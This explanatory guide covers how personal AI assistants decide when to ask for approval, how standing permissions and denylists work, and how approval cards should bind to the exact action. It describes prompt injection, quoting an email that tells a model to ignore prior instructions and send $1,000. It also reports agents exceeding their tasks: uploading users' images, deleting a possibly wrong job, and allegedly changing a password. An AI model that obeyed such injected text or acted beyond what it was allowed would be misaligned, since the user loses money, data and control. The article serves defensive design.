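# Approval prompts, standing permissions and denylists in personal AI assistants

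## What can a personal AI assistant do, and why should it ask first?

A personal AI assistant is an AI agent with lasting access to one person's accounts. It reads the person's email, chats and calendar and stores some of what it reads. It can also act in those accounts by sending messages, sharing documents, deleting files or paying bills. Much of this happens while the person is away. A wrong action may reach a client or a bank before anyone has looked at it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has little effect until someone believes it.

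Developers use three controls to decide which actions run. An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. A standing permission is a stored approval ("always allow") that lets later matching actions run without a prompt. The denylist floor is the list of actions that no standing permission can allow. It includes always-ask actions, which need a new approval every time, and forbidden actions, which the assistant's software blocks even if the user approves.

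Take Ana, an invented freelance designer, who lets an assistant handle her mail, her work chat and her supplier invoices.

### From a request to an action

The language model inside the assistant produces text and cannot open a mailbox by itself, so developers connect it to software that provides a set of tools. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something, such as search the mail or send a message.

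Suppose Ana types, "Which supplier invoices are due this week?" The software sends the model her question and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call to search her mail for invoices. The software runs the search under Ana's login and adds the results to the text the model works from. One result has an attachment, so the model writes another tool call to open it and receives the contents. This continues until the model can answer her.

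Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Its example is a batch of receipts from a business trip. A hotel charge fails because it exceeds a nightly cap. The agent does not have the figure for the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Agents are useful because they can take steps like this that nobody scripted, but the person who sets a task therefore cannot list the agent's actions beforehand.

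The controls work because a tool call is only a request, which the software can check, hold or reject before carrying it out. Some products also give the model no means of acting on its own. In Anthropic's assistant Claude Duet, a separate service adds the sign-in tokens when a request goes out to a connected app, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). An instruction to the model, such as "always ask before you pay", works only as long as the model follows it, whereas the software can enforce a rule on each call whatever the model has concluded.

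### Reading, acting and undoing

Most products mainly distinguish tools that read from tools that change something. Anthropic gives the example of a user who always lets Claude read a calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could at first only search and read. When the company added tools that send email and edit files in July 2026, an organisation's administrators had to switch them on separately (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). OpenAI makes the same distinction for work that nobody has requested. Its assistants, called Dots, may look through connected sources unprompted and save private notes, but the tools for this research cannot directly send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* adds that a user's own rules cannot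 lift those limits.

When an action does change something, it is useful to ask whether anyone can undo it. Zeltser's *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* sorts agent actions into five classes. He wrote them for corporate security teams, but they fit Ana's accounts well enough.

| Class | In Ana's accounts | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching her mail for an invoice | There is nothing to reverse, though the model now has the text |
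| Write | Moving an email to another folder | Yes, in a moment |
| Send | Emailing a quote to a client | No, she can only send a correction |
| Spend | Paying a supplier | Perhaps, if the bank or the recipient cooperates |
| Delete | Emptying the mail bin | Only from a backup, if she has one |

Zeltser would require approval for any action that has wide effects or can't be undone quickly, "however sure the AI sounds". He also points out that a tool's design can change whether an action is reversible. For example, an agent that disables an unused firewall rule instead of deleting it can turn the rule back on. Similarly, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needs the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes any file.

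Reading calls for more caution than the table suggests, because what the assistant reads can influence what it does next and can end up in a later message. Zeltser advises limiting an agent's reading to the data its work requires, and tightening control over consequential actions when the agent reads material from outsiders, which makes up most of Ana's inbox.

### The products

OpenClaw came before the large companies' assistants, and CIO Dive described a Claude feature from March 2026 as one of a series of agent pilots that followed OpenClaw's release. Users install OpenClaw themselves and choose which services to connect, including payment methods. They also have to maintain it. *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, a guide from a company that sells virtual payment cards, mentions a security hole whose fix protected only those who installed the update. Meta released Muse in September 2026 as a consumer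 app that books travel and manages email. It was downloaded millions of times and reached the top of the Apple App Store, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Amazon soon blocked Muse from its shopping site, citing privacy and security, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September 2026. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, they can use more than 4,000 apps, their own cloud computer and browser and, if the user connects it, the user's PC. They can also make purchases with the user's approval. OpenAI first offered them on its Pro plan and some business plans. By early December it had begun extending them to all subscribers of the $20 Plus plan, and to eligible plans in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Engadget could not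 get a date for free accounts when it reported the expansion in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

Claude Duet followed on 21 October and connects to more than 6,000 apps. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background* lists tasks close to Ana's: finding missed messages in Gmail and Slack, and spotting unpaid invoices in the accounting program QuickBooks or the payment service Stripe. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* explains that Duet runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a company's servers, and looks through the connected accounts every few hours. Few people have Duet, and CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reports that only US subscribers to Anthropic's Pro and Max plans can join the waitlist. As of late November, Anthropic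 had announced no wider release.

### What a prompt is there to stop

Assistants sometimes misunderstand requests. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told its coding agent, Claude Code, to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An automated check stopped the deletion because the job might have been the wrong one or someone else's. More ordinary requests can be misread too. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* warns that a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits spending but doesn't give permission to buy one.

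Developers try to reduce this problem through training. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. In the company's research on how people use its agents, Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The number of check-ins doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments.

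The model may also understand the task and still do more than the user asked. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* imagines an assistant that reviews someone's finances, finds a wasteful subscription and cancels it. Real agents have overstepped too. TechRadar reports that OpenAI acknowledged 53 cases, during research and evaluation work, in which agents uploaded users' images to outside hosting sites as unlisted links. CBS News reported that, the day before Dots appeared, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization". Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The decision shows that OpenAI considers overstepping serious enough to hold back a model, though it doesn't show how often Dots overstep.

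Finally, the model may follow instructions that the user did not give. In a prompt injection, someone else puts those instructions in an email, message or page that the model reads. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of their email, where one message tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000. This can work because the user's request and the contents of the inbox both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which text to treat as instructions. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such messages and adds other defences, but it says that even together these do not guarantee protection. It also notes that every additional tool gives an attacker more to exploit.

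OpenAI sorts the risks somewhat differently in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the October 2026 version lists manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. He objects that the second category now covers both misaligned goals and execution errors, which the old list kept apart. The objection has some force for approval prompts. If Ana's assistant picks the wrong supplier, it has made a factual mistake that a clearer request might have prevented. But more detail about the supplier would not have helped if the assistant pays the right one when she asked only for a summary, because it has then exceeded its task.

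An approval prompt shows the proposed action to the user, who knows what she wanted. If Ana never meant to pay anyone today, she can refuse, and the prompt doesn't need to identify whether the model misread her, took a step she hadn't asked for, or followed a stranger's instructions. The prompt offers no protection when the user wants something harmful, since she will approve it. Only forbidding the action helps in that case, as with Duet's ban on entering another person's account.

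### The order of the checks

Suppose the model has written a tool call. In an assistant with all three controls, the software deals with it in this order:

1. It compares the call with the forbidden actions. If it finds a match, it refuses, and the model receives the refusal as its result.
2. It compares the call with the always-ask actions. A match brings up an approval prompt, whatever permissions the user has stored.
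3. For any other call, it looks for a standing permission, or a built-in rule that lets harmless actions such as reading go ahead. A match lets the action run without a prompt.
4. If it finds no match, it shows an approval prompt. A yes runs the action, and a no goes back to the model.

The software has to check whether an action always needs fresh approval before it looks up Ana's standing permissions. Otherwise, a broad "always allow" could let a payment run before that check.

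Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets the user allow a single action, always allow actions on the current site, or decline, according to Anthropic's guide. Even after the user chooses "always allow", the extension asks before certain protected actions, such as downloading a file.

Some products also use an automated reviewer, a second model that checks a proposed action before it runs. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, most actions never reach this reviewer because the standard allow rules have already approved them. The content of those rules, written in advance, therefore matters a great deal. Without them, a task with dozens of steps would produce dozens of prompts, and an assistant that stopped at each one would save Ana very little time.

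### The email about the bank details

One of Ana's suppliers, a print shop, bills her every month. While sorting her mail, the assistant finds an email sent in the shop's name. The sender writes that the shop has changed banks, gives a new account number, and asks her to use it from the next invoice on.

The email may be genuine, since businesses do change banks, but it may also be the start of a fraud. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* notes that scammers posing as suppliers often begin with a request like this one. The article describes a nearly identical case from OpenAI's new Model Spec, in which a model allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking must still stop if the bank details differ from the previous month's. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges at the start of the document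 that its deployed models do not yet fully do so.

A false notice of this kind could consist of one plausible claim addressed to Ana, with no prompt injection. A human bookkeeper might fall for it too, and a model that did so would still be acting for Ana, but on a false belief. If the email also told the assistant to update the supplier's record and pay the open invoice at once, and the model took that as an order, that would be prompt injection, because the model would be acting for the sender.

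The assistant can now make several tool calls. It could write to the print shop and ask for confirmation, although a reply to the same email would go to whoever sent it. It could pay the current invoice to the new account. Or it could replace the account number in Ana's supplier records, which would send the next routine payment to the new account. This last step looks like the mildest because it moves no money right away and Ana could change the number back in a few seconds.

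## When does the assistant ask, and what does it show?

Suppose Ana's assistant writes a tool call that would replace the print shop's account number in her supplier records. Whether she sees an approval prompt depends on the method the developers chose beforehand. They can label each tool as needing approval or not, write a rule about an action's consequences, or let a model decide. Products often combine these methods, and any of them can let the change go ahead without a prompt.

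### Labels on tools

The simplest method is to give each tool a fixed label. In Claude's apps, Anthropic lets users set each action to always allow, needs approval or block. Open WebUI, a program for chatting with language models, groups its tools. In its everyday mode, tools that search files or read web pages run straight away, while tools that write files or run commands bring up Allow and Deny buttons. As Open WebUI's *Approvals, plan mode, and review* explains, users can also choose a mode that requires approval for every tool call, or one that requires none.

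Software can apply a label without interpreting anything, so the text of an email can't affect the result. But one tool can make both trivial and serious changes. The tool that edits Ana's supplier records can correct a misspelt street name, and it can also change the print shop's bank details so that all her payments to the shop go to another account. She gets a prompt for both changes if the label requires approval, and for neither if it doesn't. The problem is worse in a browser, where the same click tool can open a menu, submit an order or change a password.

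Developers can partly avoid having to judge each action by setting approval rules for whole websites. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic requires approval for every action on certain websites. The extension then doesn't need to work out what a button there does, but the user has to approve harmless clicks too.

### Rules about consequences

A developer can instead base the prompt on what an action does. Work, an agent from Mistral AI, asks before anything that "creates, modifies, sends, posts, or deletes" in an outside system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. A rule this broad would require approval for the change to the print shop's account number, but also for every calendar entry and every email the assistant moves to another folder.

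A narrower rule might cover only actions that are irreversible, cost money or reach other people. Ana would then get prompts for quotes, payments and permanent deletions, and her assistant could tidy her mail without asking. But it could also save the new account number without asking, because that change meets none of these conditions. The harm would come later, when a routine payment is made to that account.

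The rule for when the assistant asks has to cover changes to anything that later actions will rely on, such as bank details, passwords, mail-forwarding settings and the permissions on shared documents. These changes don't themselves move money or send a message, but they affect where money or information goes afterwards.

Approval rules also need carefully chosen categories. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* divides Duet's financial work into purchases, each of which needs the owner's approval, and back-office jobs such as invoicing, pricing and refunds. A rule written only for purchases would miss refunds, which also send money out of the business, and invoices, which go to customers.

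### Leaving the decision to the model

The model doing the task can also decide when to ask. It can use information that a label lacks, such as Ana's request, which was only to sort her mail. It may also recognise a sudden change of bank as a common sign of fraud. It could therefore stop before changing the account number, even though no rule mentions supplier records. But if it wrongly treats the email as genuine, the change looks like routine upkeep, so the same mistake leads it to change the number and to do so without asking.

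Tests of coding agents suggest that this judgment depends heavily on wording. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on a study called *Overeager Coding Agents*, which covered about 7,500 runs of four products with six models. When the researchers removed one sentence that required the user's consent, the share of runs in which Claude Code went beyond the request rose from 0% to 17.1%. Rates for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks for permission to continue. The products also differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

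Playtech.ro also describes *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, in which researchers gave three agents 2,208 vague requests to manage software and servers. The agents broke at least one of the researchers' limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Warning them about possible consequences did not make them significantly less likely to go ahead when the target was unclear. An agent can apparently be told that a deletion is serious and still delete from the wrong server without checking. Both studies used coding tasks, and the second used deliberately incomplete instructions, so these percentages are not error rates for an assistant that handles email.

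### How often ChatGPT agent asked

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, to ask the user before it finalised purchases, emails and other actions with effects in the world. The agent could browse websites, run code and read connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model correctly asked before 91.0% of relevant actions, a measure it calls "confirmation recall". Operator, OpenAI's previous browsing agent, had scored 90.8% with one model and 92.1% with another, so the new agent brought no clear improvement.

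If the 91.0% figure were accurate, an assistant taking twenty such actions a week would skip the prompt about twice. The true rate was probably higher. OpenAI says that the evaluation had limitations and that a large fraction of the recorded failures were measurement errors.

The agent did better on actions that OpenAI classed as critical. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as those on cloud documents, and before 99.9% of high-stakes communications. Testers also gave it eight tasks with a high risk of revealing sensitive data by mistake. It passed all eight, which is encouraging, though the test was very small.

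Recall drops only when a prompt doesn't appear when it should. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, so the figures don't measure how many needless prompts users had to answer. OpenAI also ran this evaluation to study the agent's own mistakes and tested prompt injection separately. The high scores for payments therefore don't establish that the agent would still ask if a web page told it not to. The scores date from July 2025 and Dots run on a much newer model, so Ana can't use them to predict how often a Dot will ask her.

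### A separate judge in Magentic-UI

Microsoft's researchers tried a mixture of labels and judgment in Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype for studying how people work with agents. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an "action guard" that checks every proposed action before it runs. The developer first gives each type of action one of three labels:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve or reject it.
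- Never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page. It runs automatically.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model with its own instructions judges whether this particular action needs the user's approval.

Uploads never reach the judge, so it can't waive the prompt for them, which limits the damage from a bad judgment. But clicks make up much of what an agent does in a browser, and a click can pay a bill or publish a post, so the judge still handles many of the actions that matter most. The labels also cover only reversibility. If a developer labelled edits to supplier records "never irreversible", Ana's new account number would go through without reaching the judge.

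In Magentic-UI, the user also decides at two other points. Before a task starts, the system shows a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit and must accept. Users can also keep an allowlist of websites, and the browsing agent needs explicit approval to visit any other site. Accepting a plan is less precise than approving an action, because a step such as "pay this month's suppliers" can look sensible to Ana before anyone knows which account numbers the assistant will use.

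Using the model GPT-4o, the Magentic-UI prototype completed 72.2% of the 643 tasks on live websites in the WebVoyager benchmark. We can learn little about the guard from this score, because in automated runs like this one the researchers removed the user and had the system approve actions automatically.

Mozannar and colleagues had no reliable record of when the system should interrupt a user for help, so they chose its instructions by trying it out, aiming for as few interruptions as possible. Anyone who measures approval prompts faces the same problem, since a figure like OpenAI's 91.0% depends on someone first deciding which actions deserve a prompt.

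### Duet's approval card

Claude Duet asks for approval with a card that, according to Help Net Security, shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, including the recipients. Before Duet emails a quote, Ana can check who will receive it and what it will contain. Software outside the model issues the card, so nothing Duet reads in an email or on a web page can answer it for her.

Reports differ on when the approval card appears. At launch, NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* reported that Duet waits for approval before it sends a message, pays for something, signs a document or deletes a file. Clubic's *Claude Duet, l’agent IA d’Anthropic qui prépare vos journées de travail* gives the same list, and Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet* adds logging in to a site. Help Net Security, describing Anthropic's more detailed account of the safeguards, reports that Duet asks before sending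 "potentially sensitive messages".

Ana sees each email before it leaves if Duet asks before every message. If it asks only before sensitive ones, a sensitive email misclassified as routine will go out without her seeing it. Anthropic's release notes mention the preview's opening but don't describe its approval rules, and the press reports don't resolve the conflict. The launch reports may have shortened a longer rule. Until Anthropic's wording is clear, users are safer assuming that some messages will go out without a card.

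Editing an account number in the supplier records isn't a message, a payment, a signature or a deletion, so based on the published lists, Ana would probably not see a card for it. The Indian Express reports that an automated classifier approves the actions that don't go to the user. In that case, the edit would need only the classifier's approval.

The user approves a purchase twice when Duet pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. According to HK01's *Anthropic推主動AI助理 關機照常幫你工作 付款簽約須先獲授權*, Duet first confirms the item with the user, and Link then asks for approval of the spending. Link pays with a virtual card, so the shop never receives the real card number.

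### What Dots do without asking

When a Dot starts work on its own initiative, OpenAI limits it to read-only research. The Dot has no tools for sending or changing anything directly, so it doesn't need an approval prompt for those actions.

In this mode, a Dot that came across the print shop's email could note the new account number for later, but it couldn't use a plugin to add it to Ana's supplier records. A well-designed card would also protect her, but only if it appeared and she read it. The drawback is that the Dot can't finish even a harmless job, such as sending the print shop a thank-you note, until Ana gives it a task.

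Outside this read-only mode, Dots can act, though purchases still need the user's approval. OpenAI's built-in limits apply to everyone, including people who never open the settings. Users like Ana can also write their own rules to cover things OpenAI has no way to know, such as which client must never receive a draft.

Rules in ordinary language need careful wording. If the rule is "Ask me before anything important", the assistant has to decide whether an account number is important. "Ask me before you change a supplier's bank details" leaves much less room for error, if the assistant follows it.

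### The reports about Muse

Claims that Meta's Muse has acted without asking rest on thin evidence. Clubic mentions that Muse changed a tester's password without consent before Muse launched on 8 September. Punto Informatico says Meta broke its promise to prevent unauthorised access to personal information and the disclosure of sensitive data, but cites no incident.

These two passing remarks should count as allegations. They don't confirm that Muse disclosed anyone's data or show which safeguard failed in the password case. If the password story is accurate, the assistant took an action that a rule about money, messages and deletions would miss. The tester could presumably set a new password, but someone who doesn't know that an assistant has changed theirs may lose access to the account when they need it.

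### The action that runs must be the action shown

Ana's approval is only useful if the software then does what the card showed. This is the binding requirement. If she approves a payment of €640 to one account, the assistant must not be able to use that approval to pay €6,400 or to pay another account.

European Union payment law has a strict version of this requirement, known as dynamic linking. When an online payment needs strong authentication, the payment provider must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The authentication code is specific to both, so if either changes, the code becomes invalid and the customer has to authenticate again.

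An assistant's software can treat a one-time approval in the same way. It stores the complete tool call, builds the card from it and, if Ana agrees, runs the stored call once. It shouldn't ask the model to write the call again after she approves, because the second version might differ from the first. Any change to the details the approval covers cancels it. For an email, those details include the recipients, the text and the attachments. For a shared document, they include who gets access and whether they can edit.

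When a check finds sensitive content in an outgoing message, Duet can remove the content and, according to Help Net Security, submit the revised version for approval. Approval should come after the revision, even when the revision looks safer, because Ana has never approved the new text and removing a paragraph can change the meaning of what remains.

NinjaCat, whose software lets companies build their own agents, shows a plain-language summary on its approval card with the choice to allow or deny, according to NinjaCat's *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)*. Summaries are easier to read than the raw fields of a tool call, but if a model writes the summary, it can leave out a detail that would have made the user refuse. It is safer for the software to copy the recipient, amount and account number directly from the call and show them beside the summary.

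Browser actions are harder to bind to an approval. A tool call to pay through an accounting program can contain the amount and the account, but a call to click a button may contain only a position on the page. The price or the recipient could change between Ana's approval and the click, so the software has to read the page again just before it clicks, compare the details with those on the card, and stop if they differ.

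Approving a purchase in two places, as with Duet and Link, raises a similar issue. The item Ana confirms with Duet has to be the same one she then approves spending on. Otherwise she could agree to buy whiteboard markers and then approve the price of something else.

Binding guarantees only that the money goes to the account on the card, even if that account belongs to a fraudster.

### When nobody answers

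Personal assistants work while their users are asleep or in meetings, so many prompts will go unanswered for hours. Until the user answers, the software should treat the prompt as refused. It should hold the action, let the assistant continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and tell the user what is waiting.

OpenAI describes a ChatGPT agent feature called Watch Mode, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation while it was using its browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account. The feature was meant to make the user supervise the work, though a user can be at the screen without paying attention. Watch Mode suits a task that someone starts and watches. A personal assistant that stopped whenever Ana closed her laptop would lose most of its purpose, so its software has to pause individual actions instead.

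When a scheduled NinjaCat run reaches a tool that needs approval, the whole run pauses and appears as "Awaiting approval". Users can filter their list for these runs. Duet applies its ordinary approval rules to background routines too, and notifies the user when something needs review.

Sometimes an approval prompt can't reach the user. Cloud 66, which provides server management tools, relies on the user's own AI program to display its approval requests. If that program can't ask the user a question during a tool call, the tools that need approval fail immediately with a clear message, according to Cloud 66's *Approving sensitive MCP actions*. Engineers call this failing closed. If the tools ran anyway, a missing feature in the user's AI program would switch off the approval requirement.

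Approving a request late can also cause problems. Suppose the assistant asks on Monday whether to pay the print shop, Ana pays the bill herself on Wednesday, and on Thursday she finds the old approval card and accepts it. The tool call is exactly the one she saw, so it satisfies the binding requirement, but she pays twice. Approval cards for payments therefore need an expiry time, and the software should check that the invoice is still open before it runs the call.

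If Ana misses the due date while the assistant waits for her approval, the print shop may charge a late fee or hold back her next order. The assistant can remind her as the date approaches, but it shouldn't pay just because time is running out, or look for another tool that would pay without a prompt. If she wants some bills paid while she is away, she can set up a standing permission beforehand.

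### Two cards for Ana's payment

Suppose the assistant has taken the new account number from the email and proposes to pay the print shop's current invoice. The table compares two cards the software could show her. The details are invented.

| Part of the card | Bad card | Good card |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Take care of the print shop's invoice?" | "Pay invoice 2211 once" |
| Amount | Not shown | €640.00, due on Friday |
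| Recipient | "Print shop" | The name on the invoice and the full account number |
| Changes | Not shown | "This account is new. Your last six payments went to an account ending in 318." |
| Source | Not shown | "The new number comes from an email dated Tuesday. Nobody has confirmed it." |
| Undoing it | Not shown | "You may not be able to get this money back." |
| Answers | "OK", "Always allow" | "Pay once", "Don't pay", "Wait while I check" |

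Everything on the bad card is true. Ana owes the print shop money and wants the invoice paid, so she would have good reason to press "OK". But the card doesn't show the account number, which is the only thing wrong with the payment. If she pressed "Always allow" instead, the mistake could repeat every month.

Adding the account number would help only a little, because few people know a supplier's number by heart. Comparing it with earlier payments makes the problem visible. The software should make this comparison rather than leave it to the model, which might treat the email as genuine and not mention the change. The comparison should use the accounts Ana has actually paid, because if the assistant has already replaced the number in her supplier records, checking those records would find no difference.

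"Wait while I check" gives Ana time to call the print shop on a number she already has. The card could suggest using that number, because the one in the suspicious email may belong to the sender.

The earlier change to the supplier records also needs a card, which can be short. It should show the old number, the new number, the email the new number came from, and a line explaining that future payments will go to the new account. Ana would then have a chance to stop the fraud before any payment was due. When the print shop sends its usual bill and nothing has changed, the payment card can be short too. Repeating every warning each month would add to approval fatigue, and Ana would be more likely to miss the line about a new account when it mattered.

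## What does "always allow" permit?

The print shop often sends Ana small questions, such as whether Thursday suits her for a delivery. Each time, the assistant drafts an answer and shows her an approval card. After the fifth card, she presses "Always allow replies to this supplier". She expects no more prompts about delivery dates, but the software must apply an exact rule, and the button's label doesn't specify most of it.

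### The fields of a standing permission

When the model writes a new tool call, the software compares it field by field with the stored permission. The table shows two rules that the software could store after Ana's click, both of which fit the words on the button.

| Field | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any agent or background routine with access to her mail | Only the assistant that sorts her mail |
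| Tool | Every tool that sends email | Only the tool that replies within an existing conversation |
| Recipient or site | Anyone writing under the print shop's name | The address Ana has used before, with nobody added in copy |
| Content | Anything | Plain text about deliveries, with no attachments, links or account numbers |
| Amount | No limit | Three replies a day, none of which agrees to a price |
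| Duration | Until Ana removes the rule | Until the current order closes, and 31 January at the latest |
| Revocation | Ana has to find the rule in the settings, and replies already waiting still go out | Ana can remove the rule from any reply it let through, which also cancels waiting replies |

A rule does not limit any field it leaves empty. Ana was looking at an email to the print shop when she clicked "always allow", but if the rule doesn't specify a recipient, the assistant can write to anyone.

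Content is the hardest field to enforce. Software can reliably detect an attachment or a long number, but whether a reply agrees to a price depends on its meaning, so a model has to judge it and may judge wrongly. Developers who don't want to rely on that judgment can leave the content unrestricted or have the assistant keep asking the user to approve every reply.

### One button, different rules

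Products record different details when a user chooses "always allow". Mistral AI puts an "Always allow" switch next to each function of a connected app, and lists functions that send or change data separately from those that only read. The permission is specific to the function but not to the recipient, so a user who always allows sending email to reach the print shop also allows email to strangers. Claude in Chrome applies the permission to a website instead, so it covers most actions on that site.

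*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes two research systems that differ in how broadly they apply a user's approval. Conleash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. Janus turns one decision into a broader rule, and tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

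Yan also tested how people without software backgrounds set standing rules. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Fifteen unrequested actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, and another 133 ran because participants approved them when prompted.

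"Ask" was a reasonable choice because one rule for sending and publishing had to cover both a short reply and a public post. Participants couldn't write a rule as narrow as "replies to this supplier", so the study doesn't show whether people would set narrower permissions in advance.

### OpenClaw's stored approvals

OpenClaw publishes the format of its standing permissions for commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes two main settings:

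- **Security** determines which commands may run. "Deny" blocks all of them, "allowlist" permits those on a stored list, and "full" permits everything.
- **Ask** determines when the user sees a prompt. "Off" means never, "on-miss" means when a command isn't on the list, and "always" means for every command.

Suppose a user chooses "allowlist" and "on-miss", and the assistant tries to search some files for the word TODO with a program called rg. The list is empty, so a prompt appears. "Allow once" runs the command without changing the list, while "Allow always" runs it and adds an entry.

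In OpenClaw's example, the entry contains a pattern for the program's location and a note that the entry came from an "allow always" click. It also keeps the text of the approved command, and the time and text of the last command that matched. The documented fields don't include an expiry date or the user's reason for agreeing.

The software keeps the stored text, "rg -n TODO", only as a record. It checks later commands against the program's location and, if the entry has an argument pattern, against the arguments, which are the words after the program's name. OpenClaw's *exec approvals advanced* confirms that entries match only the location by default. The example entry has no argument pattern, so it would also let rg search other files for a password. Approval prompts can save entries that match the exact arguments, which would keep the permission much closer to what the user saw.

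A broad entry can also cancel the restriction in a narrower one. In another of OpenClaw's examples, an entry lets the program python3 run only a file called safe.py. If the list also has an entry for python3 without an argument pattern, python3 can run any other file too.

OpenClaw keeps approval settings in both its general configuration and an approvals file on the computer that runs the command. When the two conflict, it applies the stricter setting. If Ask is set to "always" in the approvals file, the user gets a prompt for every command, even if the configuration has "on-miss", which prompts only for commands that aren't on the allowlist.

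A user also has to check that the list is in use. A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running commands without prompts as the default, and the June version dropped that sentence. OpenClaw has a command that shows which settings are in effect. Its developers also fixed a bug that let a saved approval cover more than the approved command, according to OSV's advisory on the saved approvals (2026).

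### What a rule for messages has to match

OpenClaw's closest counterpart for messages and payments is a prompt from a plugin, an add-on that gives the assistant more tools. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests*, the prompt can show how many people will receive a message, up to five of their names, and whether they are outside the organisation. For a payment, it can show the exact amount, the currency and the payee.

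These details help the user decide but don't limit what the approval covers. When the user presses "allow always", OpenClaw passes the answer to the plugin, and the plugin's code determines whether that answer has any lasting effect. One plugin might ask again about the next email, while another might send every later email without asking. OpenClaw tells developers to document which future calls their plugin will trust, and to leave out the "allow always" option where lasting trust would be unsafe.

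Unlike commands, which may recur word for word, emails rarely repeat exactly. If Ana's rule matched the full text of the reply she approved, it would probably never apply again. A rule for messages therefore has to let the text vary but fix the sending account, the tool, every recipient (including Bcc), and whether the message may include attachments or links.

The rule also has to identify the recipient by address, because anyone can send an email under the print shop's name. If the rule accepted the name alone, the email about the new bank details would count as coming from "this supplier", and the assistant could answer it without asking. Checking the address against Ana's past correspondence would exclude a stranger using a new address, but not someone who had broken into the shop's real mailbox.

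### How common are remembered approvals?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons. Fifteen of the 21 products ask the user to approve actions as they come up. The most common design among those 15 offers yes, no and an option to remember the answer, as in Claude Code and Manus.

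The researchers point out that each saved approval enlarges the set of actions that run without a prompt. Most products do nothing to shrink that set. In one place the researchers say that only OpenClaw and the administrator controls of Cursor, a coding tool, offer any way to narrow permissions. Elsewhere they add Claude Code, because its users can edit the settings file, but they say that users rarely narrow permissions they have already widened.

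The survey relied on public documentation, and one researcher coded 80% of the material while a colleague did spot checks. It also covered coding, computer-use and enterprise agents, so its counts don't show how often consumer assistants such as Duet and Dots remember approvals. The point about the growing set doesn't depend on the survey, because it follows from how the button works. If Ana presses "always allow" once a week and never removes a rule, she has 52 standing permissions after a year.

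### Can software predict what Ana would allow?

An assistant could avoid many of these clicks by predicting the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea for access to personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a future assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions with one of four choices: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

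On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%. They chose "always share" less often for finance (22.2%) than for entertainment (55.6%). Only 3.0% of participants avoided sharing any unneeded data. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases they chose "always share", a standing permission that would have repeated the mistake.

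The researchers built a predictor that combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people. Its predictions matched 85.1% of participants' decisions in the test. Limiting it to high-confidence predictions raised the match rate to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

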